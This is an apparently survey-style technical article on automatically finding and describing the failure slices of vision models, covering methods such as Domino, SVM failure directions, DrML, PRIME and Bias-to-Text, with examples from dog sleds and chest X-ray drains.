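# Language-guided automatic discovery of failure modes in vision models

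## What a failure slice is and how language models help find one

Language-guided failure discovery methods find the kinds of image that a computer vision model tends to get wrong and describe those kinds in words. A vision model takes an image and returns, for instance, the name of the main object or a box around every car. Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy, the share of test images it gets right. Because accuracy is an average, it doesn't show where the errors fall, and a model with high accuracy can still fail on most photographs of one kind.

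The *target model* is the model under examination. A *slice* is a group of images that share an attribute, such as fog or a child in the foreground. A *failure slice* is a slice on which the target model does clearly worse than on comparable images.

### How an average hides a slice

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 photographs of dog sleds and the target model labels 900 of them correctly. In 50 of the 1,000 photographs, the dogs belong to breeds that seldom pull sleds, and the model labels only 20 of these correctly.

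| Group | Images | Correct | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dog sleds | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Unusual breeds | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Usual breeds | 950 | 880 | 70 | 92.6% |

The slice makes up 5% of the images and accounts for 30 of the 100 errors, but a developer who sees only the 90% overall accuracy has no reason to suspect it. Even if the model had got all 50 images in the slice wrong, overall accuracy would have fallen only two points, to 88%. These numbers are invented, but a real classifier has shown a similar weakness. In *LANCE*, Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) edited a photograph to replace the huskies in front of a sled with schnauzers, and a widely used classifier no longer recognised the dog sled.

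Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, put a number on such a shortfall with the *performance gap*:

$$\text{performance gap} = \text{accuracy on the whole class} - \text{accuracy on the slice}$$

For the unusual breeds the gap is 90 − 40 = 50 percentage points. Johnson and colleagues count a slice as a true weakness when its gap exceeds a threshold that the user chooses, for example 20 points. The gap doesn't measure how many errors the slice accounts for, so *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) tracks two quantities. The error rate is the fraction of the slice that the model gets wrong, here 60%. The error coverage is the fraction of all errors that fall in the slice, here 30%. A useful slice is high on both. Three odd photographs that the model always gets wrong would have an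 error rate of 100% but almost no coverage, while the class as a whole has full coverage but an error rate of only 10%.

Papers differ in what they compare a slice with. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) compares it with the images outside the slice, which would make the dog-sled gap 52.6 points instead of 50. *What could go wrong?* (Csurka, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) compares it with the average over the entire image set, across all classes. By that standard, a phrase that only names a difficult class can pass as a failure description. This may suit someone who wants a survey of weaknesses, but it does not isolate the effect of an attribute within a class.

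A useful group of images needs a high error rate and *coherence*, which is how far its images share one describable attribute. A group made up of the 100 misclassified sleds has an error rate of 100%, but it may mix schnauzers with blurred shots and sleds half out of frame, which gives a developer little to act on. Even a coherent group may not be a failure slice because, as Johnson and colleagues point out, the model may do well on other images that fit the same description. If twenty misclassified sleds all stand in evening light, the light is a plausible cause only if the model also does badly on evening sleds outside the group. The claim "the model fails on dog sleds in evening light" is a *failure hypothesis*, and a fair test of it needs images that were not used to form it.

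### Shortcuts and the chest-drain case

Some failure slices arise from a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not define the class. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that fails to recognise cows on a beach because grass predicted "cow" in training. A test set from the same source also shows cows on grass, so the shortcut raises the test score. In the dog-sled class, snow or huskies could be shortcuts.

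A study of chest X-rays did the most to motivate automatic searches. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a neural network for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays with labels for 14 conditions. It measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a random positive X-ray above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance. One of the conditions was pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which is usually treated with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, in line with published results, but it was 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one.

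Drains appeared in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set, so the easy cases dominated the overall result. Unlike in the sled example, the choice of comparison matters here, because the result for films without drains is 0.10 below the overall result but 0.17 below the result for films with drains. A detector would be most useful on the films without drains, since patients with drains are already being treated and an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

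The gap by itself does not prove that the network used the drain as a shortcut. A model can also do badly on a slice because the slice is rare, its visual signs are subtle, or its labels are poor, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that the films with drains had good labels as well as a conspicuous tube. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) compared models on small pneumothoraces only, which removes much of the difference in how visible the collapse is. Most models still did well when a tube was present. Without one, every model fell to chance level when the researchers trained only a simple classifier on top of its fixed features. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that pneumothorax classifiers performed significantly differently on men and women under the natural distribution of drains, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers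 balanced the data by drain. Together these results make the shortcut the best explanation of a large part of the gap.

### Why researchers turned to language

This failure is easy to find if each image is labelled for whether it shows a drain, but the X-ray collection had no such labels. A board-certified radiologist noticed the pattern while looking through the network's mistakes, and a radiologist then had to label the test films for drains before anyone could measure the gap. Drain labels are still lacking, even though the attribute is now famous. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) reports training a separate drain detector for an experiment on the same collection. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes the same workaround for CheXpert, another chest X-ray collection, where the researchers discarded every image on which their drain classifier was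 unsure. For ordinary photographs, the list of attributes that might matter is endless, and datasets record hardly any of them.

An early approach grouped images automatically but left people to name the groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran a simple clustering algorithm on the network's internal features and compared a high-error cluster with a low-error one. Drains appeared in 17% of the X-rays in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. The algorithm had nearly separated the slice, but someone still had to examine the X-rays to see what distinguished the clusters. The same procedure failed on a collection of bone X-rays, where it did not separate the subgroups the researchers already knew.

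d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, refined the grouping step. Their method searches the target model's feature space for one compact region in which the average loss, a numerical penalty for bad predictions, is as high as possible, while requiring the region to cover a minimum share of the data (2% for images). On a model that predicts gender from faces, the regions contained profile views in one case and mostly young children in another. The researchers arrived at those descriptions by looking at the pictures, and on chest X-rays they found the results more ambiguous.

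Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influence a model or one of its features, also depend on a human reader. Singla and colleagues used them to interpret features associated with errors. For the class "purse", the error rate rose from 31% to 42% when one feature was weak, and the heat maps suggested that this feature responded to buckles. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to depend on planted shortcuts such as a text tag or a blurred background. They asked 200 people to use heat maps and other explanations to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for deployment. None of the explanation methods was effective for participants who had received no hint about the shortcut, which is a serious defect for an audit meant to find unsuspected problems.

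Language can help when a dataset has no column for the attribute that a group of failing images shares. If a computer can score how well any image matches any phrase, then "a dog sled pulled by schnauzers" works as a label that nobody had to enter by hand. The phrase also describes the failure in a form that a developer can act on.

### The component models

The models that carry out the search are called *auditing models*. The most important is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Its image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a long list of numbers, and its text encoder turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of *N* true pairs and computes the cosine similarity (a measure of how nearly two vectors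 point the same way) for all *N* × *N* combinations of image and text. It then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the *N* true pairs and lower that of the *N*² − *N* false ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step involved about a billion combinations.

The result is an *image-text embedding*, a space in which a picture of a husky lies close to the phrase "a photo of a husky". CLIP can only rank images or phrases that someone supplies; it doesn't generate text. Its scores also mean little in isolation. Csurka and colleagues found an average similarity of about 0.17 between their sentences and images, and set their cut-off for a relevant sentence at only 0.25.

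A *captioner* takes an image and produces a sentence describing it. It needs no list of candidate phrases, but later steps can't use any attribute the caption omits. A *large language model* takes text and produces text. In an audit, it can summarise a thousand captions or list circumstances in which a stop sign would be hard to see, without access to any images. Newer vision-language models accept an image and a question together, so they can do some of what captioners and large language models do.

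A *text-to-image diffusion model* generates a picture from a description. It starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by the text at each step. Some versions can also edit an existing photograph. The aim is then to produce a *counterfactual image*, in which one attribute changes and the rest stays the same, such as the sled with schnauzers in place of huskies.

### Two directions of search

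One approach starts from errors that the target model has already made and looks for words that describe them. The method of Csurka and colleagues first splits the images into hard and easy ones, using the target model's confidence or, where correct answers exist, its actual performance. It then places the images in a CLIP-style embedding, clusters the hard and easy ones separately, and scores a large list of sentences against the centre of each cluster. The best matches for a hard cluster may describe only its content. For example, "a dog sled" fits a cluster of misclassified sleds but doesn't explain why the model got them wrong. The method therefore finds the nearest easy cluster, which probably shows similar content, and favours sentences that fit the hard cluster but not the easy one. In this example, that may rule out "a dog sled" and keep "a schnauzer".

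The other direction starts from words. A person or a language model proposes a condition, a search engine finds matching images or a diffusion model generates them, and the target model's performance on those images shows whether the condition matters. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduced a tool of this type called AdaVision. A user types a description such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves the closest matches from a collection of five billion images. The target model processes them, and the user marks a few results as passed, failed or off-topic. Later rounds retrieve images more like the failures, and the language model GPT-3 suggests further descriptions to try. With AdaVision, users found that a commercial object detector from Google missed stop signs partly covered by snow.

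The two directions have different limitations. A search that starts from errors can discover a pattern nobody had thought of, but only if the test set contains enough examples of it. The validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has 50 images per class. A slice that makes up 5% of a class would contain two or three of them and, at 40% accuracy, one or two errors. Many descriptions would fit so few errors, and Gao and colleagues warn that error clusters can reflect a handful of chance mistakes. A search that starts from words avoids this limit because the images can come from any source, but it finds only failures that a person or a language model proposes, and it depends on the images matching the words.

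In Gao and colleagues' comparison, the groups that users found with AdaVision had failure rates two to three times as high as those of Domino's automatic error clusters. The difference can't all be credited to the direction of search, because AdaVision also had a person in the loop and steered towards failures as it went.

Several recent systems combine the two. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) pairs "passive mining" of errors in labelled data with "active discovery", in which a stronger model probes a weaker one for new weaknesses. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to suggest conditions that should make a task hard, such as a bicycle at night, and derives more conditions from captions of the available images. A vision-language model then scores how strongly each image region fits each condition. *GH-ESD* keeps a condition only if the target model errs more often as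 the fit gets stronger.

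## Clustering errors in an image-text embedding and naming the clusters

Domino, by Eyuboglu and colleagues, was the first method to both find failure slices and describe them in words automatically. It needs labelled images, the target model's predictions for them and an image-text embedding, but no access to the target model's internals. It embeds the images, clusters them, and describes the clusters where errors are concentrated.

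### Clustering by appearance and by error

Domino uses CLIP's embedding for ordinary photographs. CLIP is likely to represent specialised data poorly, so Eyuboglu and colleagues trained one embedding for chest X-rays and another for EEG recordings (traces of the brain's electrical activity), pairing each X-ray or recording with a doctor's report on it.

An ordinary clustering algorithm would group the vectors by appearance alone, and a cluster of sleds could then mix correct predictions with errors. Appending the target model's loss to each vector often failed to separate them, probably because one number carries little weight among hundreds. Domino instead fits a mixture model, which treats each image as a random draw from one of several clusters. Every cluster has its own average embedding and spread, its own proportions of true labels and its own proportions of predicted labels. The fitting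 algorithm adjusts all of these to maximise

$$\ell=\sum_{i}\log\sum_{j}P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

Here $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ is its true label and $\hat y_i$ is the target model's prediction. $S_j$ means membership in cluster $j$, so $P(S_j)$ is the share of images in that cluster. The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much labels and predictions count relative to appearance. At $\gamma=0$, the formula reduces to clustering by appearance alone.

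Eyuboglu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 10, a high value. Suppose the target model mistakes a photograph of a sled for a shopping cart, and two equally large clusters contain only sleds. By appearance, the photograph fits cluster A 100 times as well as cluster B. But the target model predicts "shopping cart" for 80% of cluster B and only 40% of cluster A, a ratio of 2. At $\gamma=1$, cluster A is still the better fit by 50 to 1. At $\gamma=10$, the ratio of 2 becomes $2^{10}=1{,}024$, and cluster B is the better fit by about 10 to 1. A high $\gamma$ therefore groups errors of the same type but risks mixing images that look different. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to lower $\gamma$ when the groups seem incoherent and raise it when the target model does well on them.

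Domino fits 25 clusters and keeps those in which the proportions of true and predicted labels differ most. This difference is only a rough measure of the error rate, because opposite errors cancel out. If a cluster held ten birds that the target model missed and ten empty skies that it labelled as birds, the proportions would match. To make such mixtures less likely, Domino starts from clusters in which nearly all images share one true label and one prediction.

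### Choosing a phrase

To describe a cluster, Domino averages the embeddings of its images, giving more weight to those that fit the cluster well. It subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class and compares the difference with every phrase on a list:

$$\text{description}=\arg\max_{t}\; t\cdot(\bar z_{\text{slice}}-\bar z_{\text{class}})$$

In this rule, $t$ is the embedding of a phrase. The dot product is largest for the phrase whose embedding points most strongly in the direction in which the slice differs from its class.

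CLIP vectors have hundreds of components, but two are enough to show the effect. Suppose the average of all sled images is (0.9, 0.1) and the average of a failure slice with schnauzers is (0.8, 0.5). Subtracting the first average from the second gives (−0.1, 0.4).

| Phrase | Embedding | Dot product with slice average | Dot product with difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a dog sled" | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.80 | −0.10 |
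| "a schnauzer" | (0.0, 1.0) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| "a snowy forest" | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.34 | −0.32 |
| "a bearded man" | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.08 | 0.38 |

"A schnauzer" ranks first only because of the subtraction; otherwise "a dog sled" would. One weakness of the rule is that it always returns the highest-scoring phrase on the list, even when no phrase fits. If the list lacked "a schnauzer", Domino would return "a bearded man" (last row), although that phrase hardly matches the images themselves.

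### The test on 1,235 constructed settings

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's failure slices, so Eyuboglu and colleagues built settings in which they knew at least one. Each of the 1,235 settings consists of a dataset, a model trained on it and a labelled slice on which the model is at least 10 points less accurate than elsewhere. Photographs from ImageNet or CelebA (celebrity portraits) account for 984 settings, chest X-rays for 221 and EEG recordings for 30. The researchers caused the failures by making a subclass rare, making an attribute correlate with the label, or corrupting some of a subclass's labels.

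Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. A slice counts as found if it makes up a large enough share of the best-matching group that Domino returns. A developer would not know which group that is, so the 36% measures what the output contains, not what a developer would conclude from it. Johnson and colleagues later studied what users conclude.

For photographs, the evaluation also tested Domino's descriptions of the slices. Out of thousands of phrases, Domino ranked the slice's name or a dictionary synonym first for 34.7% of rare slices, 41.0% of slices that came from a correlation and 39.0% of slices with corrupted labels. The name was in the top ten between 49% and 57% of the time. These rates are good given the thousands of phrases to choose from, but the top description was still wrong more than half the time.

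The results only partly support the idea that an image-text embedding finds better groups. Eyuboglu and colleagues compared CLIP with BiT, an embedding learned from images alone. They scored each by precision-at-10, the share of the ten images most typical of a group that belong to the true slice. With simulated models, whose errors outside the slice were random, CLIP scored 0.57, nine points above BiT. With trained models on photographs, there was no difference. This could hide a real advantage, because trained models may have other, unlabelled failure slices and a method gets no credit for finding them, but trained models are the kind developers need to check. Both embeddings beat the target model's own internal features by nearly 15 points, so the gain there came from using an embedding from outside the target model, whether or not it had learned from text. Naming the groups still requires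 text, so BiT cannot do it.

The mixture model's results also varied by slice type. On rare and mislabelled slices in photographs, it reached a precision-at-10 of 0.64, about double the next-best clustering method. On correlation slices, it did worse than a much simpler baseline that sorts images into the cells of the confusion matrix, one for each pairing of true and predicted label. If a bird detector relies on sky, its false positives will mostly be images of sky without birds, and its misses will mostly be images of birds without sky, so the cells are already close to the failure slices. Correlation slices make up 706 of the 1,235 settings, and they are also the type that a shortcut such as the chest drain produces. A developer who suspects a shortcut should therefore look at the confusion matrix before trying a more elaborate method. The naming rule would also work on the matrix's cells,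 since it needs only a group of images to average.

Domino still did reasonably well when *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reran the comparison on the 886 public settings. A newer method won, and Domino usually came second. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) extends Domino's mixture model to medical cases with several kinds of data by joining their embeddings into one vector before clustering.

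### One failure direction per class

Clustering works only if the failing images lie close together. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, make a weaker demand: the failing images of a class should lie on one side of a flat boundary. For each class they train a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places such a boundary between two groups with as wide a margin as possible. Its task is to predict from an image's CLIP embedding $x$ whether the target model labelled the image correctly. The score is

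$$h(x)=w\cdot x+b$$

The score is positive for images that the target model probably gets right and negative for those it probably gets wrong. The vector $w$ is perpendicular to the boundary, so moving along $-w$ leads towards harder images.

The same score ranks captions. Let $r$ be the embedding of a generic caption, such as "a photo of a cat", and $c$ that of a more specific one, such as "a photo of a white cat on the grass". The method computes

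$$\hat c=\frac{c-r}{\lVert c-r\rVert}$$

and picks the caption for which $h(\hat c)$ is most negative. Subtracting the generic caption leaves only what the specific one adds, so a caption gets no credit for naming the class.

If the errors follow no simple pattern, an SVM will do little better than chance on held-out images, a warning sign that Domino lacks. Jain and colleagues introduced a correlation between age and gender in CelebA, so that old men and young women dominated the training data, and trained a model to classify faces as old or young. The stronger the correlation, the better the SVMs predicted the model's errors. Old women and young men made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the images that the SVMs flagged as errors.

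Replacing CLIP's features with the target model's own made the method much less useful. The target model had fitted its training images perfectly, including the few old women among them, and the resulting SVM ranked images much as the model's own confidence did. Features from another image classifier were only slightly worse than CLIP's. As in the Domino experiments, the grouping required features from a model other than the target, but not necessarily one trained with text.

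On the X-ray collection from the chest-drain study, the method exposed a disproportionate share of errors on anterior-posterior views, which hospitals often use when a patient is too ill to stand. These views made up 38% of the X-rays of patients without effusion (fluid around the lungs), but 55% of the target model's errors and 60% of the images that the SVM flagged. The explanation came from the collection's records of viewing position, not from a caption.

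The main drawback of this approach is that it finds only one direction per class. If a model fails on both schnauzers and sleds at dusk, a single boundary may capture only the more common failure, whereas Domino could put them in separate clusters.

### Testing a classifier with sentences

Domino and the SVM method can find only errors that the test images contain. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) introduces DrML, a method that needs no test images. It applies to a classifier that takes CLIP embeddings as input. Since CLIP's text and image vectors have the same length, a developer can give the classifier the embedding of "a photo of a gull in the forest" and treat the prediction as if it were for a photograph.

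It is not obvious that this should work, because CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the embedding. The offset between them is the *modality gap*. For an image embedding $x$ and the embedding $y$ of its caption, the gap is $g=x-y$. Zhang and colleagues prove that text can replace images without loss under three conditions:

- The gap is the same vector for every pair.
- It is at right angles to the directions in which images differ from one another.
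- Apart from their component along the gap, the image embeddings average to zero.

The proof concerns a linear classifier, which multiplies the embedding by a matrix of weights $W$, trained with squared error and a penalty on large weights. Under these conditions every image has the same component along $g$, so that component carries no information about the class. Any weight on it would shift the scores of all images equally and only increase the loss. Training therefore produces $Wg=0$, and

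$$Wx=W(y+g)=Wy+Wg=Wy$$

The image and its caption receive the same scores.

Real embeddings meet the first condition only roughly. On COCO, a set of photographs with human captions, the average gap for an object class pointed in almost the same direction as the overall average gap, with a cosine similarity of 0.94. For single image-caption pairs, the similarity was 0.70, or an angle of about 45 degrees. A set of sentences is therefore a better substitute for a whole slice than one sentence is for one picture.

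Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on COCO images to detect 80 kinds of object. Its macro F1 score, an average over the 80 kinds that accounts for both false alarms and misses, was 67.9% on images and 54.3% on captions. Captions often leave out objects that are in the picture, which may explain part of the drop. Centring the embeddings, by subtracting the average image embedding from each image embedding and doing the same for captions, raised the caption score to 61.7%. Even without centring, predictions for an image and its caption agreed 96% of the time, but this is only 10 points above the 86% agreement for a classifier with random weights.

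Later work found that closing the gap can lower accuracy. In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026), a shift that closed CLIP's gap on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, distorted the embedding and significantly lowered accuracy. One explanation, from *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026), is that CLIP classifies an image by comparing its scores across all class names, and a shift can reorder those scores even as the average gap shrinks. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) proves that this cannot happen if the shift is at right angles to one set of embeddings, because moving that set then changes all its distances to a given point in the other set by the same amount, so nearest neighbours stay the same. DrML's second condition is therefore the one to check before trusting sentences with a new embedding.

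To search for failures, a developer lists attributes and combines them into sentences. One test used Waterbirds, a dataset in which 95% of the waterbirds in the training images appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Zhang and colleagues combined 200 species with four places and phrased each of the 800 combinations in 80 ways. They used the average probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label to predict its accuracy on real images. A second test used a classifier of coloured shapes that had been trained only on orange triangles and green squares.

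| Slice | Forecast from text | Accuracy on images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 32.6% | 32.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 70.3% | 65.2% |
| Green triangles | 16.4% | 6.2% |
| Orange squares | 29.9% | 3.4% |
| Pink triangles | 50.4% | 98.6% |
| Red triangles | 56.5% | 99.5% |

The forecasts from text are very close for birds. For shapes, they included the two real failures but also pink and red triangles, on which the classifier was almost perfect. Zhang and colleagues count pink triangles as a correctly identified failure because the training data contained none, but the classifier's accuracy on images contradicts this. A slice that DrML flags is therefore only a possible failure until someone tests the classifier on images from it.

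The wording of the sentences also matters. On a dataset of faces, the correlation between performance on text and on images was 0.10 when the researchers entered a bare list of attributes and checked whether the label was right. Using the label's probability instead raised the correlation to 0.18, and turning the list into a fluent phrase raised it to 0.70. A poorly worded template could therefore hide a real failure or indicate one that doesn't exist.

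Text can help correct a classifier's errors as well as predict them. When Zhang and colleagues continued training the bird classifier on sentences about its weak slices, accuracy on images of waterbirds on land rose from 32% to 56%. This is good evidence that the classifier applies the same decision rule to sentences and images, at least for birds and backgrounds. The method has trouble with properties that are hard to put into words, such as texture or orientation, and it does not apply to classifiers that are not built on an image-text embedding. *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (2023) tries to get around the second limit by using CLIP as a proxy for another classifier, and it gets the attributes from a large language model. Its results depend on how faithfully the proxy reproduces the other classifier's mistakes.

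### Tags before errors

*PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) reverses Domino's order by describing the images before looking for errors. The tagging model RAM labels every image with words such as "grass", "night" or "hang". For each class, PRIME discards rare tags and then tries every combination of up to four of the rest. A combination counts as a failure slice if enough images carry all its tags (at least 30 in one experiment) and accuracy on those images is at least 30 points below the class average. Every tag must also be necessary, meaning that dropping any one raises accuracy by at least 10 points for pairs, 5 for triples and 2.5 for sets of four.

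The necessity test keeps irrelevant words out of the description. In Living17, a dataset of 17 kinds of animal, the target model classified 86% of apes correctly overall. On images outside the search data, accuracy was 69% to 73% for apes with any one of the tags "hang", "branch" and "black", about 55% for any two, and 41% for all three. A method that tested one attribute at a time would have missed most of this drop.

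Such a search is prone to false discoveries. A class with 100 tags has about 4.1 million combinations of up to four. Most match too few images to count, but some of the rest will look like failures by chance. Rezaei and colleagues therefore tested the 132 failure slices found in Living17 on unseen images. About 86% of them still showed a drop of at least 25 points, so chance explains few of them. The 132 are not all distinct, however. For cats, "tiger + walk" and "bengal tiger + walk" appear as separate entries with identical accuracy.

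Rezaei and colleagues also found a reason to distrust clusters when they measured distances between CelebA portraits in CLIP's embedding. Two portraits that shared at least five annotated attributes were farther apart than two random portraits 34% of the time. If distance were unrelated to shared attributes, this would happen 50% of the time. A cluster will therefore usually include some images that lack the relevant attribute and leave out some that have it. The SVM method is less affected, since images can be far apart and still lie on the same side of a boundary.

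PRIME depends on its tagger, RAM, instead. In a check on 100 butterfly images, 87% of RAM's tags were correct, and RAM found 82% of the tags it should have. The tags aren't linked to specific objects, so "white" may describe the fox or the wall behind it. The search also combines only tags that are present, so it cannot directly describe the most dangerous slice in the chest-drain case, which consists of X-rays without a drain.

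### What a fixed phrase list does to the output

All these methods describe failures in words supplied beforehand. Domino's lists were long and mostly generated automatically. For ImageNet, Eyuboglu and colleagues put each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia after "a photo of". For CelebA, they used a language model to fill the blanks in thirty templates and kept the 10,000 most plausible phrases. A list of single words has no entry for a black ape hanging from a branch, and thousands of its entries don't describe animals.

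This effect appears in other researchers' runs of Domino. For clusters of misclassified foxes in Living17, Rezaei and colleagues obtained "the desert", "the arctic", "oil shale" and "the titanic sinking". The first two at least suggest a background to check. Zhang and colleagues report a description that mentioned coast guards for bird photographs that showed none. Both groups were promoting a rival method and chose Domino's settings themselves, but such results are unsurprising given the naming rule. As with the bearded man in the invented example, Domino can choose a phrase because it points in roughly the right direction and nothing better is on the list. CLIP's own biases may also influence the choice.

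A short list of captions written for the task gives more readable results. For the old faces that the CelebA model got wrong, Domino's top phrases included "tina turner" and "carole lombard", an actress of the 1930s. The SVM method of Jain and colleagues returned "a photo of a young woman who has heavy makeup on". Both outputs point to women, and the second is easier to understand, although "young" is wrong for people labelled "old". But the SVM method had only about 300 captions to choose from, which combined CelebA's own attributes with "person", "man" or "woman". In a test on CIFAR-100, Jain and colleagues made one of five subclasses rare in each of 20 broader classes. The SVM method ranked the right subclass first in 80% of cases, but it chose from only the five subclass names, so guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

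A longer list of candidate phrases is more likely to contain the right one, but it also includes more wrong phrases that can outscore the right one. A short list avoids most of these wrong phrases but limits the audit to attributes the list's author already had in mind.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object to any description borrowed from a separate auditing model, because it may not reflect how the target model reached its answer. Their method instead requires the target to be a *concept bottleneck model*, which first predicts named concepts, such as "dark skin" in a photograph of a skin lesion, and then computes the label from those predictions. The method groups errors by their pattern of concept predictions. It switches each concept on and off, and describes a group using the concepts that most change which images belong to it. The description comes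 from the target model's own intermediate predictions, but the developer has to build the model this way from the start, and its concepts are again a fixed list.

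## Turning captions and language-model knowledge into testable failure descriptions

Domino and the SVM method can only return phrases from a list written beforehand. Methods that use captioners or large language models generate their own phrases, so they can name attributes that nobody listed. But plausible descriptions of failures are easy to produce, so the value of these methods depends on how they check the descriptions against images.

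### Keywords from the captions of errors

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, introduced a simple method of this kind called Bias-to-Text. It usually works on one class at a time. A captioner describes every image of the class that the target model got wrong, and a keyword extractor picks up to 20 words and short phrases that stand out in those captions. CLIP then scores each keyword $a$ by comparing the misclassified images with the correctly classified ones:

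$$s(a)=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{wrong}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{wrong}}}\cos(x,a)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{correct}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{correct}}}\cos(x,a)$$

Here $\cos(x,a)$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of image $x$ and keyword $a$. A word such as "bird" fits both groups about equally and scores near zero. If "bamboo" had an average similarity of 0.21 to the misclassified images and 0.18 to the others, its score would be 0.03. Kim and colleagues apparently multiply scores by 100, so they would report this as 3. Their scores reach 7, and two average cosines cannot differ by more than 2.

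The formula closely resembles Domino's naming rule, and the main novelty of Bias-to-Text is the source of its phrases. The embeddings all have length one, so the score equals the dot product of the keyword's embedding with the difference between the two groups' average vectors. Domino computes the same kind of product for each cluster, whereas Bias-to-Text treats all the errors in a class as a single group.

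On Waterbirds, where most waterbirds in the training images appear on water, the keyword "bamboo" scored 2.85 for the waterbird class. Bamboo forest is one of the land backgrounds, so the keyword is more specific than the dataset's label, "land". Kim and colleagues also ranked the waterbird images by their similarity to "bamboo" and computed an AUC of 0.29, which means a random correctly classified waterbird was closer to "bamboo" than a random misclassified one only 29% of the time. Across all keywords for the class, the correlation between score and AUC was −0.95.

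That correlation says little about whether the score works. Both numbers summarise the same CLIP similarities on the same images, so a word that lies closer to the errors will almost inevitably raise one and lower the other. A more independent check is the target model's accuracy on images whose captions contain the keyword, which Kim and colleagues list in an appendix:

| Class | Keyword | Score | Accuracy on class | Accuracy on captions with keyword |
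|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | forest | 2.12 | about 75% | 61.5% |
| Waterbird | branch | 1.20 | about 75% | 35.7% |
| Ant | flower | 1.03 | 30.0% | 20.9% |
| Ant | black | 0.10 | 30.0% | 18.1% |
| Horizontal bar | playground | 5.09 | 70.8% | 9.5% |
| Wardrobe | cave | 1.83 | 60.7% | 0.0% |

Some of these gaps are very large. The classifier mistook horizontal bars in playgrounds for swings, and it failed on wardrobes in dark rooms, which were common in the photographs from low-income countries. But a larger gap often doesn't mean a higher score. "Branch" has a much larger gap than "forest" but only slightly more than half its score. One reason is that the score grows with the share of errors that show the attribute. If 30% of the errors showed a forest and 10% showed a branch, "forest" could score higher even though the classifier did worse on branches. The score therefore reflects an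 attribute's share of the errors more than its error rate, so a rare condition that nearly always causes failure can rank low.

The target model, itself a CLIP classifier, tended to label ants on flowers as bees. Its accuracy was 9 points lower on ants with "flower" in the caption than on all ants. The flowers plausibly caused some errors, but the classifier got 70% of all ants wrong, so they can account for only a small part of the problem. "Bee" was also a high-scoring keyword for ants, so either some images showed bees or the captioner made the same mistake as the classifier. For the class "fly", the keyword "bee" exposed mislabeled images.

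Retraining gives stronger evidence that the keywords matter. Kim and colleagues used the keywords to sort training images into groups, then trained a new classifier to do well on its worst group. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 47.7% to 90.4% for blond hair in CelebA and from 62.6% to 90.7% on Waterbirds, about as high as with human group labels. But both datasets have well-known shortcuts, so these results do not show how well the method works on unfamiliar ones.

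The main keywords stay the same when the captioner changes. All five captioners in one comparison produced "man" for blond hair, "forest" and "bamboo" for waterbirds, and "beach" for landbirds. Finer terms such as "rainforest" came from only one of them. Scores depend more on the auditing model. For blond hair, "player" scored 0.35 with CLIP and 2.67 with BLIP-2, another vision-language model, so the cut-off of 1.0 that Kim and colleagues used to select keywords for Waterbirds would keep the word only with BLIP-2. On chest X-rays, the method failed at the first step because the captioner produced phrases such as "broken nose".

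### Where keywords fall short of human descriptions

*Clarify* (Lee, Lam et al., 2024) compared Bias-to-Text with human-written descriptions. Its interface shows the correctly classified images of a class next to the misclassified ones. The user types a phrase, CLIP splits the images by their similarity to it, and a score shows how well the split separates errors from successes. The researchers used the interface to describe failures in 31 ImageNet classes, including "sliding door", where the classifier recognised doors inside buildings but missed every sliding door on a car.

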